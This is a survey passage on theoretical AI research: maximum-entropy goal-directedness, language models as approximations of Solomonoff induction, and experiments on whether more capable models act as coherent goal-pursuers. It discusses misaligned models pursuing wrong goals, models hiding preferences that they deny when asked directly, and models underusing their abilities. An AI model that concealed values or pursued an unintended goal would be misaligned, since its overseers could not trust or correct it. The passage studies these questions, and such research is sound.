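$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \log_2 \frac{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid h_t)}{1/n_t}\right]$$

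Here n_t is the number of actions available at step t, and h_t is what the system knows at that point. π_β is the most random policy that still achieves a certain level of expected utility. The number β sets that level, with β = 0 for purely random actions and very high values for perfect ones, and one uses whichever β predicts the system best. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.)

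A thermostat that always makes the right choice between on and off scores 1 bit per decision for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. If it makes the wrong choice a tenth of the time, it scores 0.53 bits. For a goal it can't affect, such as the temperature next door, it scores zero. So the thermostat that failed Kenton and colleagues' test has a small but positive amount of goal-directedness by this measure, which depends only on how the thermostat behaves with the heater it has.

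A chess program with 30 legal moves could score up to 4.9 bits per move. If the only goal is to win, and 15 of the moves keep a won position won, a program that plays perfectly scores 1 bit, the same as the thermostat, because the goal only narrows the choice from 30 moves to 15. If the goal is to win as quickly as possible, and only one move does that, a program that finds it scores the full 4.9 bits.

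The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of U, and Shah's proof applies here too. With the utility function U_π, a robot that always twitches the same way gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards a particular utility function, a limited set of them, or chosen variables such as temperature. Someone still has to choose these, just as Yudkowsky had to assume that the hospital administrator cared about lives. An exact score is also hard to compute for chess, because it requires the value of every move in every position that could follow, and calculating those values takes the kind of exhaustive search Shannon described in 1950.

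## Neural networks as approximations of universal prediction, 2024 to 2026

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Prediction is also all that Solomonoff induction does. Since 2024 several researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have argued that training a large enough network on varied enough data brings it closer to Solomonoff's ideal. Their argument starts from how training scores a network's predictions.

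### What log-loss rewards

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its log-loss. The log-loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, 90% gives 0.15 bits, and 10% gives 3.3 bits.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair coins and biased coins that land heads nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin, tosses it many times, writes down the results, and starts again with another coin. The network sees only the written results. Out of every 1,000 sequences, about 700 start with heads, and about 530 of those have heads on the second toss too, so after one head, another follows 75.7% of the time. A network that gives heads a probability of 75.7% on that second toss has the lowest possible average loss, 0.80 bits, compared with 0.81 for a prediction of 70% and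 0.92 for one of 90%.

Bayes's formula gives the same number. One head raises the probability of a crooked coin from 50% to 64.3%, so the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757. The two methods also agree after any other run of tosses. Both give 56.7% after a single tail and 89.9% after ten heads in a row. A network with the lowest possible log-loss therefore responds to a new coin as a Bayesian would, although nobody gave it the formula and its weights stay fixed while it reads the tosses. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network has learned from many sources how to learn about a new one.

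The argument is about the predictions, not how they are made. A long table of sequence counts would predict just as well without doing any inference.

### Random programs as training data

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated training sequences with programs instead of coins. If a fair coin flip determines each bit of a program, programs appear in proportion to Solomonoff's weights. Of the training sequences that begin with the same data as the earlier three-program example, 32 out of 41 would continue with a 0, so the prediction with the lowest log-loss gives 0 a probability of 78%, the same as in Solomonoff induction.

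A network with unlimited training data would therefore converge to Solomonoff induction, provided that it can represent the right predictions and that training finds them. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these two conditions unrealistic and say that the conclusion follows tautologically from them. Experiments are needed to find out what a real network learns.

For their experiments, they used a language with seven instructions and let each program run for 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. They also changed the odds of the instructions, which made interesting programs 137 times more common, and proved that a prior altered in this way can still be universal. They compared five network designs. These included transformers, which are used in large language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained three sizes of each design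 on 64 million sequences.

Tests on 15 small computing tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on data from random context trees made the results easier to check. The best possible predictor for the context-tree data is context-tree weighting, the method used in Veness and colleagues' agent.

Larger networks generally predicted better on all three kinds of data. On the context trees, the largest transformer matched the best possible predictor and the largest LSTM came very close. This is good evidence of convergence on an ideal predictor, but the ideal here is a mixture over context trees, which an ordinary computer can calculate exactly.

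The results on random programs are harder to interpret, because nobody can compute what Solomonoff induction would have predicted. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on its loss, using a shortened version of the program that had produced each sequence. Every network's loss was below this limit. But they describe the limit as rather loose, so Solomonoff induction's loss may be much lower, and the networks could still be far from the ideal.

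The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on. Context-tree weighting works the same way at any length, so the transformer that matched its score at 256 symbols had not learned that method in a form that works on longer sequences. Networks trained only on random programs did slightly better than guessing on the 15 computing tasks, which suggests that some of what they had learned was general.

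Size also matters because a program that runs for 1,000 steps might need a network with 1,000 layers, although shortcuts often exist. To converge to Solomonoff induction itself, networks would therefore have to keep growing as well as get more training.

### From random programs to real data

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tried a similar idea on real data. Random typing is more likely to produce a program that prints Shakespeare than the text of Shakespeare itself, because the program is shorter. Running random input through a computation therefore produces structure that a model can learn. Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights and trained transformers on the output. Under suitable conditions, repeating the random computation many times approximates a prior like Solomonoff's.

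Bloem then tested the transformers on six simple datasets, including text and code, without further training. They predicted all six better than chance, and larger transformers did better. On some datasets they beat a Markov model, which predicts the next character by counting what followed the last few characters (up to five) earlier in the text. They did worse than the Markov model on some artificial sources, although Bloem had designed those sources so that a better solution exists. When Bloem trained the transformers further on real data, they learned faster and generalised better than models that had not first been trained on random data.

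This supports the careful guidance claim, since the idea of training on random computation came from the theory and the training helped. It is less clear how much of the benefit depends on Solomonoff's weighting. Bloem mentions that other researchers have usefully trained vision models on fractals or on the frames of one long video, so almost any varied structure may work.

Neural networks look less like universal predictors when they are judged by compression. Anyone who can predict a file well can also compress it, because predictable symbols need few bits. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large pretrained models compress data very well, but worse than standard programs once the size of the model is counted too. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, so a 14-gigabyte network that halves a one-gigabyte file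 does not provide a short description of it. This measure underrates a network that people use for thousands of files, because its size then needs to be counted only once. The researchers also trained small transformers on text, images and audio. They found that these models did well on several kinds of data at once but generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not seen, which is not what one would hope for from a universal predictor.

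The most ambitious step is to apply the log-loss argument to language models. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory and experiments and argues that predicting the next token across diverse tasks implicitly trains a model to do Bayesian inference about the current task. This is plausible because text is a mixture of many authors, languages and subjects, and the opening of a document is evidence about which of them it comes from, just as the first tosses are evidence about the coin. But the mixture's weights depend on how much text of each kind is in the training data, not on program length. The main dispute became whether this difference matters.

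### Small average errors and rare sources

No real network reaches the lowest possible log-loss, so it is important to know what a small shortfall costs. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, proved in October that the answer depends on whether one averages over sources. Let ξ be the ideal mixture, w_μ the weight it gives to a source μ, and η the network's extra log-loss over a whole sequence, in bits. If one draws sources at random according to their weights, the network's extra squared error is at most 0.69η on average. For a particular source, however, its total squared error S can be as large as

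$$S(\mu, \rho) = O\left(\log \frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

where ρ is the network's predictor and O(…) means "up to a constant factor". In Solomonoff's mixture, 1/w_μ is about 2^K(μ), so the second term grows exponentially with the complexity of the source.

Suppose the ideal mixture gives a weight of one in a million to a source that begins with a string almost no other source produces. A network predicts exactly as the mixture does, except that after this string it gives 50% to each possible value of the next bit, for 10,000 bits. The string comes up in about one in a million sequences, and each bad prediction then adds at most 1 bit to the loss, so the average loss per sequence rises by only about 0.01 bits. But when the sequence does come from the rare source, the network guesses at random and gets about 5,000 bits wrong. If the source is deterministic, the ideal mixture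 makes fewer than 20 mistakes on it, by the same halving argument as for Solomonoff induction.

Li and Teng prove that no better general guarantee is possible, because on infinitely many computable sources, some nearly ideal predictor does this badly. They suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on average across benchmarks but badly on some unusual tasks. The result also gives designers a reason to include more examples of rare tasks in the training data. If a rare family of tasks is raised to 1% of the data, the factor that multiplies η falls from a million to about a hundred.

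The guarantee also depends on the reference machine. Suppose a network is trained with one machine's prior and tested with another's. If the switch changes the complexity of sources by up to ten bits, the factor multiplying η in the guarantee can reach about a million. Li and Teng also leave open what happens on sequences longer than those in training, where Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed.

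An agent has a further problem, because its own choices determine which predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studied this problem in the same month. Suppose the training data come from an agent that presses a right-hand button in one episode out of 1,000. A network could wrongly predict a large reward for that button, and its average log-loss would barely rise. A planner that picks the action with the highest predicted reward will then press the button because of that error.

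Always pressing that button makes the situation 1,000 times more common than it was in training, so the error in that situation can be 1,000 times larger than one would expect from η. If the environment is also one in a million, the two factors can multiply to a billion. The environment's rarity adds nothing as long as the agent can't tell from its observations which environment it is in. But Suwandi proves that the two factors do multiply for infinitely many computable environments.

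Suwandi also gives a guarantee for plans. If an agent's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the network's estimate of a plan's value is wrong by at most

$$\delta + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}$$

where δ is the probability that the plan leads to a situation more than c times as common as in training. With δ at 3%, c at 100 and η at 0.0001 bits, the error is at most 0.09. Reducing η a hundredfold makes the second term only ten times smaller, and when two plans are nearly tied, even a small error can reverse the choice between them.

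The same errors affect some proposals for making agents safe. In one, called Golden Handcuffs, a pessimistic agent hands control to a mentor when it predicts too low a value. An agent with an approximate predictor may hand over at the wrong moments, so Suwandi calculates a safety margin that ensures it never misses a handover the ideal agent would have made. These October results are all theorems, and they assume that η is small. Nobody has measured η for a real language model, and comparing the model with Solomonoff's mixture would require computing the mixture.

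### The approximation view in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* contains the fullest current statement of the view. Genewein and colleagues place all machine intelligence on a continuum with AIXI at the far end, which real systems can approach only from below. They suggest that pretraining a network on internet-scale data can be viewed as a bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. They also cite work suggesting that most of AIXI's difficulty could in principle be moved into its predictor, so that a general agent would consist of a very good predictor with explicit planning added.

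The algorithms that provably get closer to AIXI with more computing power are impractical, and no such proof exists for pretraining, which is practical. Language models have improved fairly predictably as they have grown, but people have observed this only for the sizes and tasks they have tried.

The right comparison for a trained language model is also not obvious. AIXI starts without any training data, so Genewein and colleagues say that its proper counterpart is a network together with its training method, and that a trained model should be compared with an AIXI given the same training data. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, thinks this kind of comparison is still incomplete, because Solomonoff induction predicts one sequence, while a language model learns from a collection of documents. Joining the documents end to end adds information that was in none of them, such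 as their alphabetical order. Young therefore proposes a mixture of Solomonoff priors and updates their weights after each document. This predictor's average error, relative to the true source of the documents, goes to zero as the collection grows. Young also proves that the new class of predictors is identical to the old one, so the proposal changes only how one uses Solomonoff induction.

Genewein and colleagues call their own arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and say that current models have clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They concede that universal AI theory arguably hasn't been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine. They accept that the average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in this one. They also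 note that AIXI can't represent itself, though the embedded agents of 2025 address this.

Their reservation about brute-force search, which fails even in chess, matters most for the guidance claim. They credit progress to better priors, rules of thumb and learned estimates of a position's value. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* explains why learning helps so much. The time a universal search like Levin's needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution's code, and learning can shorten that code by giving short names to pieces of program that have often been useful. If experience shortens the code from 40 bits to 20, the search becomes about a million times faster.

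So computing power seems to help more when a system uses it to learn what to try than when it uses it to try everything. This fits the careful guidance claim. But if a description is short because similar programs worked before, its length depends on the problems the system has already worked on, and Solomonoff's prior doesn't include that experience.

### Where the preference for short programs comes from

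In January 2026, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim rejected the approximation view outright in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They distinguished statistical compression, which follows Shannon's information theory and uses the frequencies of symbols and patterns, from algorithmic compression, which looks for a program that generates the data. For example, statistical compression fails on the digits of π, but algorithmic compression works because a short program can generate them.

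Their main argument is that log-loss rewards a network only for matching the data it gets. The formula doesn't list programs or give shorter ones more weight. If the bag had held nine crooked coins for every fair one, the network would have learned those proportions just as readily. Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks came to favour short programs because the researchers had generated data that favoured them. On this account, more computing power brings a network closer to its target without changing the target.

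This is correct, and it is consistent with Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem, which assumes training data generated by random programs. But it weakens the case for extending their result to internet text. Zenil and colleagues claim only that low log-loss doesn't guarantee that a network has learned to weight programs by length, not that a network can't learn to do so. They also accept that the newest systems, such as Fable and Astra, combine language models with methods that construct and test explicit programs, and they don't regard these systems as purely statistical.

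They supported the argument with an experiment on 11,250 simple mechanisms for generating bits, such as repeating patterns and rules that combine earlier bits. They picked 48 of these as targets. Each predictor received the first 16 bits of a target's output and had to predict the next 64. The two mixtures in the table average over all the mechanisms that fit the first 16 bits.

| Predictor | Bits predicted correctly | Mechanisms recovered exactly |
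|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54.4% | 0 of 48 |
| Context-tree weighting | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| Mixture weighted by program length | 65.4% | 5 of 48 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 74.8% | 8 of 48 |

The mixtures clearly outperformed the transformer, but they had a large advantage because they started with a list that contained the right answer. The transformer had to learn from scratch on the same 16 bits. Grau-Moya and colleagues claim that networks become Bayesian by training on a great many sources, but this transformer trained on only one. A fairer test would first train it on sequences from thousands of the other mechanisms.

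The experiment also gives little support to Solomonoff's weighting, since the mixture that favoured short programs did worse than the one that weighted all candidates equally. One reason may be that the experimenters chose ambiguous targets, in equal numbers from four families, rather than drawing them in proportion to their weights. Two other estimates of simplicity gave 64.3% and 71.7%, and the second recovered 18 mechanisms, the most of any method. Having the right list of candidates helped in every case, but the benefit of preferring simple ones depended on the measures of simplicity and success.

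A later version of the paper adds a test of 26 language models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion weights. The models predicted the next digit in streams of 0s, 1s and 2s. Zenil and colleagues compared them with a counting method that predicts each digit according to how often it has appeared so far. If a mixture gives this method a weight of 10%, the mixture's total log-loss cannot exceed the method's by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, on each model's worst stream, the best model's loss exceeded the counting method's by 4.5 bits, the median model's by 36.5 and the worst model's by 128.

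These results rule out only a mixture that gives the counting method at least that much weight. When Zenil and colleagues extended the streams to 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit leveled off about 7 to 13 bits behind, as would mixtures that gave the counting method a weight of between 1 in 128 and 1 in 8,192. Such a weight seems reasonable for text, since people rarely write long strings of random 0s, 1s and 2s. Three other models kept falling further behind, which an exact mixture containing the counting method could not do. An approximate mixture could do so for a while, because Li and Teng's theorem allows large errors on rare sources such as random digits.

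The test is also the most direct attempt so far to see whether scale brings language models closer to weighting programs by length. Zenil and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish an effect of scale in either direction. Their measure is 0 for a mixture that weights programs by length and 1 for the counting method. From the smallest model to the largest, it fell from 1.42 to 0.08 among the Qwen3.5 models but rose from 0.70 to 1.63 among the Gemma 4 models. When the researchers put a space after each digit, most of the fall among the smaller Qwen models disappeared. Some models also gave most of their probability to tokens other than the three digits, and the analysis had to discard that probability.

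There is little evidence that language models make predictions by a procedure that approximates Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested that these models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples is a sign that they roughly approximate it. It may be, but a Bayesian mixture over the kinds of text people write would have the same ability.

The strongest reply to Zenil and colleagues is that the preference for short programs might come from the network instead of the data. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) goes further. It adds a penalty to the log-loss for the overall size of the network's weights, which engineers often do in practice. The penalised loss is

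$$\mathcal{L}_n(f) = -\log_2 P(S_n \mid f) + \lambda_n\,\mathcal{N}_n^p(f)$$

where S_n is the training data, f is the function that the network computes, 𝒩 measures the size of its weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper compares the function with the lowest penalised loss to the one that gives the shortest total description, meaning the length of the program for the function plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. As tasks become more complex, the ratio between the two total lengths approaches 1.

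If this result carries over to practice, ordinary training has something like Solomonoff's bias toward short programs. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights and that λ is set using the length of the shortest description, which can't be computed in general. It also describes choosing one function, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over all of them. And it holds only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how strong the bias is in a given language model.

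### Which results would tell the accounts apart

Better prediction with scale can't settle the dispute. A larger network can store more patterns and detect longer ones, so someone who thinks language models are statistical compressors also expects larger ones to predict better. Better compression can't settle it either. In the experiment with the 48 targets, context-tree weighting had a far lower log-loss on the next bit than the transformer (0.81 bits against 6.89), but predicted the following 64 bits no better.

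Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that look equally random to statistical methods but come from programs of different lengths. For example, each bit in a sequence might be 1 if exactly one of the bits 17 and 20 places back is 1, and 0 otherwise. With suitable starting bits, a method that looks back at most 16 bits finds almost no pattern, although the rule is very short. Solomonoff induction would soon predict the sequence perfectly. If networks that had never trained on rules of this kind also learned it from the sequence alone, and made more mistakes on rules with longer programs, counting patterns would not explain the result. Failure would be less informative, since a bounded approximation might be too small to learn the rule.

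A second experiment could test where the preference comes from. It would use pairs of rules that are absent from the training data and agree on everything the network has seen of a sequence, but predict different continuations. If one rule's program is five bits shorter, Solomonoff induction favours that rule by 32 to 1. If the network's odds also roughly doubled with each bit of difference, over many pairs, it would be weighting programs by length. If its odds instead followed how often similar patterns had occurred in its training data, the statistical account would be right. The researchers would need many pairs because the choice of reference machine can shift the odds for any one of them. They would also have to check that the result holds under trivial changes in presentation, since adding a space after each digit undid much of the trend among the Qwen models.

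## Whether more capable AI systems act more like goal-pursuers, 2023 to 2026

Coherence theorems don't determine what kind of mind training will produce. One prediction is that more capable AI systems will behave more like pursuers of a single consistent goal, because a system that works against itself wastes resources and scores poorly. The opposite prediction is that a more capable system does more kinds of things for more kinds of reasons, so a single goal describes it less well. Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out which is right, mostly by testing language models.

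### Ranking sixty minds

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) called the second prediction the hot mess theory of intelligence and tested it with a small survey of scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis.

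The raters judged the smarter entities to be less coherent among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike. They largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because they understood the coherence question differently. They had to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that people may simply find it harder to follow what smarter creatures are doing. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but have plans that are harder to guess. Sohl-Dickstein presented the survey, which collected the opinions of 11 people, as a pilot study.

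Even if the raters were right, a less coherent agent can still achieve more. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with 100 units of capability that applies 30% of them coherently would then have an effective capability of 30, compared with 8 for an agent with 10 units that applies 80%. This weakens the essay's reassuring conclusion that a superintelligence is unlikely to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman skill. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reduced the argument to two premises, that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent and that stronger agents are less coherent, and the conclusion that people are therefore safe. The first premise is false if people are less coherent than nematode worms, since people are far more dangerous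 to other animals than worms are. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking instead how much influence a system has on its environment.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "coherence". In a later online discussion, one participant distinguished relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. An infant has about five possible actions and uses them quite well to get fed and get to sleep. An adult can carry out far longer plans but has many more interests that conflict with each other. Relative coherence may therefore fall as a child grows up while absolute coherence rises, so both predictions could be true.

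### Steady errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was a member of the team. They gave a language model the same task at least 30 times and checked whether it failed in the same way each time. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake again and again, while a hot mess should make different ones. They split the error into two parts,

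$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much single results scatter around that average.

Suppose a programming task comes with ten automatic tests. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. The first model in the table always fails the same two tests. The second passes each test 80% of the time, and the third passes each 95% of the time.

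| Model | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Passes each test 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

In this example, incoherence is the probability that a second attempt would pass a test that the first attempt failed. The third model is the best of the three and also the most incoherent, because its few failures are accidents. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't mean that a model behaves erratically overall.

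Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering difficult science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench), and answering questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a log-loss version of the formula.

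On all of these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions generally need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split each model's attempts at each science question and software bug into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent.

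The link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors may have another explanation, because a model that is struggling with a problem may both reason longer and make unpredictable errors. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning that occurs without a larger budget therefore looks more like a result of the model's difficulty with a problem than a cause of it.

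Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If variance starts at four times the squared bias, incoherence is 80%, and averaging four answers lowers it to 50%. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

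### What happens with size

The evidence on model size is weaker. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made less incoherent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a long, narrow valley by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each network had to predict the next step from its current position, then continue from where that step landed. Larger networks ended up closer to the bottom on average, but bias shrank much faster with size than variance did. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

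An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, disputes this reading. It argues that the small networks missed the bottom because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at some other point, so their bias doesn't model the pursuit of a wrong goal. It adds that in most of the experiments with language models, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. The critique's main objection is to the definition of incoherence. By this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, while a superintelligence that almost never failed could be highly incoherent, as the third model in the table is.

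Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed with some of these points and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a better name for what they had studied. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", and in their online summary Hägele and colleagues call its relationship with intelligence "inconsistent". They describe the result on long tasks as their most robust finding. That seems right, because one would expect difficulty alone to have the opposite effect. A model that can't do a task will usually fail again on a second attempt.

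They still infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, partly because systems that optimise a fixed quantity are a tiny share of all systems that change over time. The critique quotes a reply from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so we can infer little from the small share.

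The experiments also leave out the most worrying case, a capable model that has learned a goal different from the intended one. They are informative mainly about capable models that try to do the right task and fail. Every task had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not rewarded anything much different from it. If training rewarded the wrong thing, they worry that consistent errors would come to outweigh random ones, because both variance and the failure to learn the training objective shrink as models improve.

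### Choosing between a parrot and a property right

If a model's choices are consistent, a utility function fitted to some of them should predict the rest. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with the letter of the one it preferred. They repeated the questions with the outcomes in both orders and counted how often the model chose each one.

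They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to fit the answers. For two outcomes x and y, the fitted probability that the language model prefers x is

$$\Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Suppose a language model chooses x over y 84% of the time and y over z 84% of the time. If all three variances are ½, the average for x must be one unit above that for y, and the average for y one unit above that for z. The averages for x and z are then two units apart, so the model should choose x over z about 98% of the time. If it did so only 60% of the time, this utility function would not describe its preferences well.

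The fit improved steadily with size and general ability. Preference cycles, like the one in the pizza example, became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also treated gambles more consistently. A model's utility for an even chance of $100 or nothing should be halfway between its utilities for those two outcomes, and the gap between this prediction and the models' answers shrank as they became more capable. The gap also shrank when models had to judge the probabilities themselves, such as the chances of the individual candidates in "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028."

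Another test was whether models value things as means to an end. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that differed in how likely they were to lead to a good or a bad ending. In more capable models, the utilities of the starting situations were closer to what the endings and probabilities implied. The effect disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead.

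These results are the best evidence for the first prediction, at least for hypothetical choices. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance and used the fitted utility function to predict answers they had left out of the fit, so Shah's proof that some utility function fits any behaviour is not an objection to their results.

### Whether the preferences depend on the question

Averaging over the two orders can make a model appear indifferent when it isn't comparing the outcomes at all. For example, a model that always answers "A" picks x when x comes first and y when y comes first. But a strong average preference can't arise this way, because if x wins 95% of the time over both orders combined, it must win at least 90% of the time in each. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had stronger average preferences, so their choices must have depended less on the order.

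They took the stronger preferences as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming complete. This doesn't follow in Thornley's sense of completeness, because the format allowed only the answers A and B. Someone forced to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album will name one of them, whether or not they have a preference. Finding a preferential gap would require taking pairs that come out near 50–50, slightly improving one option, and checking whether the model still has no preference.

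Changing the wording is a harder test than changing the order. In one experiment, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but the utility function still failed to predict up to 40% of the answers.

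Questions about human lives gave a more troubling result. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They also note that a model with such a pattern may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. They regard the pattern as a hidden value that direct questions fail to reveal. An equally natural reading is that the model has no settled view and gives different answers to the two kinds of question. Deciding between these readings would require testing which answer predicts how the model allocates something, such as places in a clinical trial.

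The researchers also trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new scenarios. The model's preferences are therefore linked to some extent, because separately memorised answers would have changed only one at a time.

### How hard a model tries

A model can have consistent preferences and still put little effort into satisfying them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. An earlier score by MacDermott and colleagues gave higher marks to an agent that performed better. The new one compares an agent with what it could have done:

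$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of ability} - \text{random score}}$$

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the simplest task, the model must build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. For a 9-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.9 centimetres, and averaging nine measurements reduces it to 0.3 centimetres.

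To find out how well a model could do, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder who makes errors as large as the model's and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. If the simulated builder's towers average 16.8 centimetres and the model's average 16.2, the model improves on random choice by 1.2 centimetres and the builder by 1.8, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 67%. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score 100% if it does as well as the simulated builder with the same errors.

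A second task gave the heights and asked for two towers as close in height as possible, which tests whether the model will think through the alternatives. A third also required it to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined the earlier ones, including measuring the heights.

None of the eight models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly used its full ability on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that they may have. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse tower than it could have.

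The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single long conversation than when they had to organise the task themselves, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main reason for the gap. Models performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that the answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't close the gap.

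The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to measure a lasting trait, though one that had little to do with ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was all they had to do, but no better than the others when building was one step in a longer task. These results count against a simple form of the first prediction, that more capable models automatically try harder. But Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 on models that are now old, and they left out models trained to reason at length, which kept making up the environment's replies.

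A low score is also hard to interpret. Training may have taught these models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would give them a reason to stop measuring early. Vul and colleagues' ideal chooser stopped after one sample for a similar reason. A model that scores 67% might therefore be failing to use its abilities fully, or it might be using them fully to pursue several goals, including building the tower.

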